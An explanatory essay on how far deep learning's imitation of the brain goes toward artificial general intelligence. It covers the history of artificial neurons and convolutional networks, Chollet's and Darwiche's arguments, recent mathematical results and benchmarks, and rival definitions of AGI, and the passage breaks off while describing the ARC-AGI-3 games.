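# Is deep learning's imitation of the brain enough for artificial general intelligence?

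## What did deep learning take from the brain?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) by training networks of many layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the network makes few errors. Current language models, image generators and the programs that beat human champions at Go all work this way. The units are called artificial neurons because the two scientists who first described them were trying to describe nerve cells.

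Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system with the breadth and adaptability of human cognition, though researchers dispute the exact definition. A narrow system, by contrast, can do only the tasks it was built or trained for, so a Go program cannot play cards. People who hope to get from narrow systems to AGI have often looked to neuroscience because, as Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues wrote in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the human brain is "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible".

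### The artificial neuron and how it learns

An artificial neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1 has a total of 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, so it outputs 0.7. If the bias were −0.7 instead, the total would be −0.1 and the unit would output zero.

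A layer is a set of such units that receive the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Layers between the network's input and its final output are called "hidden". Without the bend in f, each layer would compute a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. A linear function of a linear function is still linear, so a hundred layers could do no more than one.

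Training sets the weights and bias by gradient descent. Suppose the unit above should have produced 1.0 instead of 0.7. Half the squared error is ½(0.7 − 1.0)² = 0.045. The slope of that error is −0.3 with respect to the first weight, −0.15 with respect to the second (its input was half as large) and −0.3 with respect to the bias. Gradient descent moves each number against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.83 and −0.385, the bias becomes 0.13, and the output rises to 0.7675. Training repeats this over a very large number of examples.

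Most weights in a deep network are far from the output, and working out which of them should change after an error is called the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it with the chain rule of calculus. It passes the output error backwards layer by layer, multiplying at each step by the weight that carried the signal forwards and by the slope of f, to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), which reported that hidden units trained this way come to represent important features of the task that nobody specified.

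A trained network generalises if it performs well on cases that were not in its training data. How hard this is depends on how those cases differ from the training data. If a network was trained on photographs of cats, another photograph of a cat differs only in detail, but a cat made of folded paper is out of distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the training data.

### From nerve nets to the perceptron

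The artificial neuron goes back to McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They reasoned that because a neuron either fires or does not, its firing can represent a true or false proposition. They assumed that a neuron fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at once, that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing, and that the wiring never changes. From these assumptions, they proved that a net of such neurons can implement any logical expression in a broad class. One of their examples is the illusion that a cold object feels warm when it touches the skin briefly, but only cold when it touches the skin for longer. They wrote the illusion as two logical formulas and drew a small net that produces it.

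McCulloch and Pitts's nets did not learn. They knew that real nerve cells change with experience, but they substituted fictitious fixed nets that would behave the same way. They added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, the historian Matthew Cobb calls the 1943 framework "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems connect.

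Neural networks took their idea of learning from psychology. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, used this idea to design a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine". Its retina of sensory points fed a layer of association units through random connections, which in turn fed a set of responses. An association unit fired when its excitatory inputs minus its inhibitory ones reached a threshold. Units active during a reinforced response gained strength, which made that response more likely next time. Rosenblatt meant this as a theory of the brain and published it in a psychology journal. He thought that no refinement of his predecessors' logical nets could account for biological intelligence.

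Neuroscience gave deep learning the idea of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, but the mathematics of fitting weights to data came earlier. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field, points out that early networks trained on labelled examples were essentially variants of linear regression, which Legendre and Gauss had worked out by the early 1800s.

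*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recounts how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a perceptron, which has a single trained layer, cannot learn "exclusive or", the function that is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. To be on for either input alone, the unit needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To be off when both inputs are off, it needs b ≤ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 as well, so the unit is wrongly on when both inputs are on. Two hidden units solve the problem. One detects "at least one", the other detects "both", and the output subtracts the second from the first.

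Hidden units need credit assignment, and here the field reached outside biology. Quanta Magazine describes backpropagation as an idea not directly based in neuroscience. The people who first saw what it meant for intelligence were nonetheless a circle of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists, as Hassabis and colleagues note, so the two fields had not yet parted company. (Whether a brain could run such an algorithm is a separate dispute.)

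### The visual cortex

The best-documented case of deep learning borrowing a whole design from the brain came from research on cats. In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had spent hours recording from one cell in a cat's visual cortex, with little result. When they put a new slide into their instrument, the cell "went off like a machine gun", as *The life of the cortical column* quotes Hubel. Such cells had stayed silent when shown spots of light, but they responded to an edge at a particular angle.

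Hubel and Wiesel sorted the cells into two types. A simple cell responds to an edge at its preferred angle in one place. A complex cell also prefers an angle but tolerates shifts in position, as *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* explains. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* describes the wiring Hubel and Wiesel guessed at, in which a simple cell collects signals from several earlier cells whose small patches of the visual field lie along a line.

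Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, described in *Neocognitron* (1980), is a network modelled on simple and complex cells. It alternates layers of S-cells, which correspond to simple cells and detect a feature, with layers of C-cells, which correspond to complex cells and respond to that feature anywhere in a neighbourhood. Successive pairs of layers detect larger and larger patterns. The network organised itself by "learning without a teacher". Fukushima reported that, in simulation, each cell in the last layer came to respond to only one pattern, whatever the pattern's position and despite small changes in its shape or size.

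*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* calls Fukushima's neocognitron the first convolutional neural network. These networks slide one small set of weights across the whole image, so an edge detector learned in one corner works in every corner. This gives the network an inductive bias, a preference built in before training, towards treating objects as the same when they move. Yann LeCun later trained such networks with backpropagation instead of Fukushima's self-organisation. *The Role Of Biology In Deep Learning* (2022) traces the citations for shared weights from LeCun to Rumelhart, and from Rumelhart to Fukushima.

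Deep learning's smaller techniques have a looser connection to the brain. Dropout switches off a random subset of units on each training example, which helps a network generalise. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the random firing of real neurons, while the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano, in The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, traces it to synapses that fail to transmit. They also differ over max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in a neighbourhood. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to complex cells, and Buonomano to mutual inhibition between neighbouring cells. Since they link the same techniques to different features of the brain, the resemblance is probably loose enough to fit several.

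### Replay and reward

Two further borrowings come from the study of memory and of animal learning. Both show influence running in a circle.

In 2015 researchers at DeepMind, the company where Hassabis and most of his co-authors worked, published a network called DQN that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Successive frames of a game look much alike, and training on them in order makes learning unstable. DQN therefore stores past moments and trains on them again later, which is called experience replay. Hassabis and colleagues say that a theory of mammalian memory directly inspired this technique, and *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) gives the same origin. According to that theory, the hippocampus records an event after a single exposure, then replays it during sleep and rest so that the neocortex can absorb it slowly. Hassabis and colleagues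 call DQN's store "a very primitive hippocampus".

But the memory theory itself began with a fault in artificial networks. A conventional network that learns one task and then another tends to overwrite what it learned first. The theory of a two-part memory system, proposed in 1995, was meant to explain how brains avoid this, and it later suggested a way to fix the fault in artificial networks.

Temporal-difference learning has a similar history. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions pay. The method keeps an estimate V of how much future reward to expect in each situation, and corrects it at every step without waiting for the final outcome:

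V(now) ← V(now) + α × [reward + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

Here α is the step size, γ discounts later rewards, and the quantity in square brackets is the prediction error. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the approach in close contact with research on animal conditioning, particularly the finding that once an animal has learned that a light means food, a tone sounded before the light acquires value too, even when no food follows. The formula gives the same result. With no food, a value of 1 for the light and 0 for the tone, and γ = 1, the error at the tone is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If α = 0.1, the tone's value then rises to 0.1.

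An algorithm inspired by animal behaviour then gave neuroscientists an explanation for recordings from brain cells. Wolfram Schultz had recorded from cells in monkeys' midbrains that release the chemical dopamine. The cells fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably came before the juice, they fired in a burst at the signal instead, and if the juice didn't arrive, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the prediction error in the formula behaves the same way. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications*, argue that neuroscience has more to gain from such algorithms.

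Hassabis and colleagues count such matches as validation, reasoning that an algorithm the brain uses is a plausible part of a general intelligence. This seems right, but it leaves open whether a general intelligence needs that algorithm or could use a different one.

### The transformer

The design behind current language models owes much less to biology. Around 2015 the favoured networks for language were recurrent. They read a sentence word by word and carried an internal state forward, somewhat as a brain does. The transformer, which engineers at Google introduced in 2017, dropped the recurrence. It can draw on all positions in a text at once, each tagged with its place in the order. The network computes three lists of numbers for each position, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one position's query by another's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score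 for how much the first should draw on the second. It then converts the scores to proportions and gives each position a mixture of the values in those proportions.

Transformers use an operation called attention, a name that has caused some confusion. Earlier networks imitated primate vision by processing one region of an image and then choosing the next. Hassabis and colleagues describe those networks, and also credit research on how attention is directed to memory with inspiring work that helped machine translation. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, also credits the brain with inspiring transformers for images, on the ground that attention is essential in human perception. Buonomano disagrees, because attention in the brain selects, guided by expectation or will, whereas a transformer's attention rates the relation between all pairs of words. A transformer's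 attention also multiplies two sets of activities with each other, while most network operations multiply activities by stored weights, and he thinks neurons would multiply activities together awkwardly at best. He has the better case on the mechanism, which engineers devised with only the name and some of the early motivation coming from neuroscience.

Transformers also brought in-context learning into prominence, in which a model learns from the text in its input without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given three invented nouns with their invented plurals can often supply the plural of a fourth in the same pattern. It loses what it learned once that text is removed. Buonomano remarks that transformers have no working memory of their own and compensate by lengthening the input at each step.

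### What the borrowing left out

The artificial neuron was a drastic simplification in 1943, and in most respects it still is. The main omissions are these.

- Spikes. Neurons signal in brief electrical pulses, and the rate and pattern of the pulses can carry information. An artificial unit passes on one number. Even the all-or-none firing that McCulloch and Pitts began from has gone, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 is flat everywhere else, and gradient descent needs a slope.
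- Dendrites. A real neuron receives its inputs on a branching tree, where position matters. *The Role Of Biology In Deep Learning* describes how the standard "point neuron" discards this structure and reduces each input's influence to a single weight. According to Quanta Magazine, matching the complexity of one biological neuron takes a network of five to eight layers.
- Cell types. Neurons vary in shape, length and chemistry. A single cell that registers stretch in a maggot has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. The units in an artificial layer usually all follow one formula.
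- Neuromodulators. These chemicals spread widely and change how whole circuits behave over seconds to minutes. "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network," the neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine.
- Innate wiring. Rosenblatt assumed that the important networks are largely random at birth, and training still usually starts from random weights. Human infants, by contrast, already have some grasp of space, number and objects, which Hassabis and colleagues listed in 2017 among the things most AI systems lacked.
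- A body. Animals learn by acting on their surroundings, and their brains regulate hunger, temperature and heartbeat while they do so. A language model learns mostly from text that other people wrote.

A long list of brain features that deep learning leaves out proves little. Hassabis and colleagues distinguish the procedures a brain follows from the physical means it uses to carry them out, and argue that AI can mostly ignore the physical means. Spikes may be only a physical means, since a living cell has to send signals somehow. Neuromodulators seem harder to dismiss, because they may help decide when and what a brain learns. To find out whether a given feature matters, researchers have to build it into a network and measure the difference, because studying the biology alone can't settle the question.

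### Three claims inside one question

To ask whether this partial imitation is "enough" for AGI is to run together three claims that call for different evidence.

The boldest claim is that layers of weighted units trained by gradient descent, which deep learning already uses, will be enough for artificial general intelligence once they have more data and computing power. Past progress gives this claim some support. According to Quanta Magazine, networks grew from about three layers in the 1990s to dozens and then hundreds in the 2010s because computer scientists learned to run calculations in parallel on smaller chips, and much of what AI can now do followed. This growth did not depend on any new discovery about neurons. Because the claim is about existing systems, tests of those systems provide direct evidence for or against it, especially tests on kinds of problems that were not in their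 training.

A rival claim is that AGI requires borrowing more from the brain. Hassabis and colleagues argued in 2017 that the brain is worth studying closely because it is the only known example of a working design, and such designs are probably rare among the vast number possible. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, expects added biological detail to help networks reason, though he warns that too much of it uses up computing power and energy. Hurt, in *AI and the Human Brain*, reports the stronger opinion that it is "no accident" that the most biologically inspired models have performed best. The transformer does not fit that opinion well. A brain-inspired system's success is also only weak evidence for more borrowing, because the feature taken from biology may not be what caused it. An ablation can test this by removing or replacing only that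 feature and checking whether the system loses the ability.

Others think resemblance to the brain is irrelevant. Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017) quotes LeCun telling an audience that year, "You can get inspiration from biology, but you don't want to just copy it." Buonomano expects AI and neuroscience to keep diverging, and AI to keep succeeding. His best evidence is the transformer, which shows that a design very unlike the brain can bring large gains in language. It would show the same for general intelligence only if transformers had general intelligence, which is disputed. Someone who thinks resemblance is irrelevant can still expect deep learning in its present form to fall short, because whatever it lacks might be something no brain has ever done.

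## Can a system reason well at set tasks without general intelligence?

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player. In the 1970s many people had believed that chess required the whole range of rational human thought. Allen Newell, a pioneer of computer science and psychology, wrote in 1973 that chess involves reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue needed only to look ahead through possible moves and replies, judge the resulting positions by rules its engineers had supplied, and choose the move with the best outcome it could force. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that chess requires general abilities in humans but not in machines.

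AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned much of its skill. Świechowski (2022), in *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence*, calls it a major breakthrough, but it was still a narrow system. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wrote in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or its successor outside board games. He also describes OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

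A system can beat the best humans at a demanding task without general intelligence. It is harder to say whether a system could do well at hundreds of tasks and still lack general intelligence. Before today's language models existed, two researchers gave reasons to think it could.

### Fitting a function

*Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) distinguishes two ways of solving a problem. A model-based system represents how something works and reasons from that representation. A function-based system fits a function to examples of inputs and their correct outputs, as a student fits a curve to lab measurements.

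His example is a balloon with a lever resting on top. If you blow in different amounts of air and record how far the lever rises, you can fit a function that predicts the lever's position. But you can't use that function to predict what happens if somebody pinches the balloon, because that requires a model of the mechanism.

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that neural networks fit functions and do not reason. He thought deep learning had shown that some abilities people associate with thought, such as recognising objects or speech, need only a fitted function. He pointed out that many animals have such abilities. Dogs recognise spoken words and parrots imitate them, but neither has human intelligence. He did not count AlphaGo as a counterexample, because it combined neural networks with search and other techniques that were decades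 old.

Darwiche acknowledges that any behaviour, intelligent or not, can be described as a function from inputs to outputs. His argument therefore also needs the premise that the functions behind human reasoning are too large for a network to hold or for anyone to estimate from data. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. When a road is closed, a driver with a map can work out a detour, but a driver with only a list of turns is stuck, because no list of limited length can cover every combination of closures.

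Current language models partly avoid this difficulty. The network computes a fitted function for roughly one word at a time, but each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. A model can therefore write out a long chain of intermediate steps, and the length of the calculation no longer depends only on the network's size. So "it only fits functions" is no longer a good reason to think that a model can't reason from anything like a map, though this doesn't prove that it does.

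### Buying skill

Chollet's argument applies regardless of how a system works inside. He distinguishes intelligence, the process of acquiring skills, from skill, the product of that process. A chess program is a product of its engineers' intelligence, and Chollet considers it "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" on which someone writes a proof.

Developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more training data. To show how far data alone can go, Chollet describes a table that stores past situations along with the right action for each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar one and returns the action stored with it. The table can handle only situations close to the ones it holds, but with unlimited examples it could master any video game. More data would raise its score without making it better at generalising.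 In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning systems were conceptually similar to this table, though he allowed that later evidence might show otherwise.

He therefore defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill "over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the system has before it starts a task, and experience is what it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test demands beyond what the training situations required.

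Chollet measures that difficulty by the length of computer programs. Take the shortest program that performs perfectly in training and the shortest one that performs well enough in the test. Suppose the test program is 1,000 bits long, and turning the training program into it takes 200 bits of instructions. The difficulty is then 200/1,000 = 0.2. If the training program already passes the test, the difficulty is zero. For a single task, leaving out his weights for how much each task matters, the idea of the whole formula is:

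intelligence = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes it similarly, as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

Two systems might learn the same new card game and each win 80% of their test games. In made-up units, the game has a difficulty of 0.2. The first system starts with 0.1 of relevant knowledge and needs 0.3 of practice, while the second starts with 1 and needs 3. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of knowledge and practice gives the first a score of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and the second a score of 0.2/4 = 0.05. On Chollet's definition, the first is therefore ten times as intelligent at this task, although a ranking by games won would put them level.

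Nobody can make this calculation for a real language model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task, and nobody knows how much of a model's training text is relevant to a given task. Chollet presents the definition as a useful guide, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

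### How a score can mislead

Chollet's complaint is that a high score may reflect skill without intelligence. A score can also overstate the skill itself.

Contamination happens when test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data. Developers gather this data from across the internet, where people post and discuss tests. The model can then give the right answer because the answer was in its training text.

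A network can learn shortcuts even if no test questions have leaked. Gradient descent strengthens whatever reduces the error, including features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training examples. Chollet mentions image networks that rely on surface texture. A network that identified cats by their fur could do well on new photographs of cats and then fail on a line drawing, which has no fur. Keeping the test questions secret would not expose this, because secret photographs of cats also show fur. To expose it, testers have to remove the accidental feature and keep the real one.

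### The record in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good check on contamination because there are no known answers to leak. Hard problems whose answers are kept private are the next best check. Tier 4 is the hardest level of one such set, FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI runs. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had now reached 97.6%. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI issued a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections probably account for some of the rise, but hardly for most of it.

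On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of open mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chat service. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it claims some success on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%.

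It is still unclear how many of these results are correct. Leech and colleagues found that 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem stated in the file, but not that this theorem is the problem mathematicians had in mind. By 10 October, nobody had checked that for the collection. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one argument and two papers that relied on it. OpenAI repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings.

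In late November, at least one of the best-known results, OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was still awaiting verification. In a Financial Times interview relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof had made his own work easier, but he did not know whether anyone understood it.

Other results have had closer checks, with mixed outcomes:

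- Navier–Stokes. In September OpenAI announced a solution to this problem about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the accompanying paper do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution.
- Yang–Mills. Five outside physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that the equations behind much of particle physics have a sound mathematical basis, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof.
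- VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of this conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation on 23 November. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) says that Anthropic's passed three independent proof checkers, but found no record of a full review by human mathematicians.

The strongest case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof within about a day. So there is little doubt that the theorem proved is the Riemann hypothesis.

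Claude worked on the proof with Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and found a substitute for a step that does not work for whole numbers. He credits Claude with the crucial steps after that. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, according to the mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands the proof.

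Memorised answers can't explain a certified proof of an open problem, and a lucky shortcut is unlikely to pass a checker that tests every step. A table of stored situations couldn't produce the proof either, unless it already held something very close to it. This seems to be good evidence that current systems can reason, at least in mathematics, which is well beyond what Darwiche or Chollet credited deep learning with. It is much weaker evidence that these systems learn efficiently. OpenAI has not disclosed the name of the model behind the 722 manuscripts or how much mathematics it trained on, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its skill came from the sheer amount of training data.

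### The case that general intelligence is already here

The argument that narrow success doesn't show general intelligence is strongest against systems that succeed in only one field, such as mathematics. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that language models are no longer limited in this way. The four academics come from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science.

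Erika Johnson sets out their case in an article for the University of California. They define general intelligence by its breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within each). They reject several requirements that people often add. In their view, general intelligence need not be perfect, because no person is, and it need not cover every task, work the way a brain does or exceed human ability.

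We judge other people's intelligence by what they can do, and Chen and colleagues judge machines the same way, using three levels of increasingly demanding evidence. The first level covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In March 2025, judges in a Turing test, where people chat by text and guess whether the other party is human, took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The expert level includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. In February, Chen and colleagues claimed only the first two levels for the best language models. A certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though produced with a mathematician's help, would be a serious candidate for the third.

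They also answer common objections. Language models make things up, but people have false memories and biases. Models have no body, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Another objection is that models only recombine patterns from their training data, so they must fail on truly new problems. The autumn's proofs, if they hold up, are stronger evidence against that objection than anything available in February.

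Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism", in which they predict failure just beyond whatever AI has achieved, then retreat when it succeeds. The accusation has some merit, because language models have since done two things that researchers had treated as unsolved. Darwiche asked in 2017 whether deep learning could pass a science test for middle-school pupils, and Świechowski wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet succeeded in transferring learning across a large number of really diverse tasks.

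But Darwiche thought the standards for success had become easier to meet. Early machine translation researchers measured how far a system fell short of perfection. By 2017 the main use was reading foreign web pages, where any translation that conveyed the gist counted as a success. Chollet has not made his criterion stricter in response to these successes, either. He wrote in 2019, before any of them, that no level of skill at a task would demonstrate intelligence unless the task was to learn a broad range of new skills.

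Published replies to Chen and colleagues criticize their framing more than their evidence. In the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher objects that they move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two were the same, and argues that the question itself is a bigger problem than their answer. Another objection is that they treat a person and a language model as two black boxes that can be compared by their outputs, even though the concept of intelligence comes from people, while engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting text. This objection is weaker than it looks, since knowing what a system was trained to do doesn't reveal what abilities it acquired. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's three co-authors, says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful".

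Chollet gave a better reply in a paper more than six years earlier. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence because people aren't born knowing chess and must have used a general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a machine that got its skill some other way. Skill across many subjects makes the inference more plausible, but a developer can also produce that breadth by training a model on text about every subject.

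### Scoring the abilities separately

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace this argument with a measurement. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing people's results on many mental tests, to list these abilities. They chose ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and tested two OpenAI models.

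| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information in long-term memory, as GPT-4 had two years earlier. It already had full marks in mathematics in 2025. The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so gains in mathematics since then add nothing to the total.

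The choice to weight the ten abilities equally affects the result. Because the scores are added, having no long-term storage lowers a model's total by only 10 points. Multiplying the scores would treat each ability as indispensable, and GPT-5 would have scored zero. Chollet would also object to the list of abilities. He argued that tests of general AI should leave out acquired abilities such as reading and writing, because a system that learns efficiently will pick those up anyway.

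The scores are also getting old. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used those that Hendrycks and colleagues had published a year earlier. GPT-5's 57% should not be used to judge GPT-6 Astra or its successors, particularly in reasoning and vision.

### Which definition gives which verdict

AGI had arrived by February 2026 according to Chen and colleagues' definition. GPT-5 did not meet the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues. It fell 43 points short of a full score, and 10 of those points were for long-term storage, so no improvement in mathematics could have made it AGI.

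None of this evidence can show whether a model meets Chollet's definition, because none of it measures how much knowledge and practice the model needed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, argues that those based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. It also argues that Chollet's may be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle, because researchers apply it through ARC, the puzzle test he designed for the purpose.

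If AGI means the breadth and adaptability of human cognition, there is good evidence that current models have breadth, but not that they have adaptability. Proofs of famous conjectures can't show adaptability, because developers have prepared their models thoroughly for mathematics. The evidence has to come from tasks that nobody prepared the models for.

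## Can current models work out a kind of problem they have not met?

In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as efficient learning and published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a handful of examples, so remembering the answers to earlier puzzles doesn't help much. ARC has since had two successors, and the three tests are now called ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize foundation maintains them, tests new models on them and runs a yearly contest.

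### Grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives the solver two to six pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a "before" and an "after". The solver then gets one more "before" grid and has to produce the "after". The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, as Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains. One of the rules it mentions is that objects move as if gravity pulled them. A small made-up puzzle of that kind, on grids of five rows, could go like this:

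1. In the first pair, a red cell in the top row ends up at the bottom of its column. The rule could be "move to the bottom" or "move down four cells".
2. In the second pair, a blue cell starts in the third row and also ends up at the bottom. It moved only two cells, so the rule can't be a fixed distance.
3. In the third pair, a grey bar lies across the fourth row. A green cell above it drops to the third row and stops, and the bar stays where it was. So coloured cells fall until something blocks them, and grey cells don't fall.
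4. The test grid has the same grey bar and two yellow cells, one above the other with a gap between them. No example had yellow cells, or two cells in one column. The lower cell should land on the bar and the upper cell on top of the lower one.

An answer counts only if every cell is right. The puzzles assume no schooling, only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as a basic grasp of objects, numbers and space.

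Human scores depend on who is tested. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post that collects the human results, reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles and together solved all of them. In an independent study, 1,729 people recruited online averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, as having the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but being "resistant to brute force". Programs could solve some ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying combinations of simple operations (rotate, recolour, crop) until one reproduced the examples. ARC-AGI-2 makes that search much longer by combining several rules in one puzzle or making a rule depend on context. In a version of the gravity puzzle, for instance, cells might fall only if their colour matched a marker in the corner, and rise otherwise.

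ARC Prize tested people on ARC-AGI-2 in San Diego, where each attempted 33 test grids on average. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), concludes that people with no prior training can solve every task. A task counted as solvable once a few people had solved it, so an average person would not necessarily score 100%.

### Games without rules

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), at each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions. Nobody tells it which cells form an object, what the actions do or what counts as winning. It has to find this out by acting, then plan a route to a goal it has had to guess.

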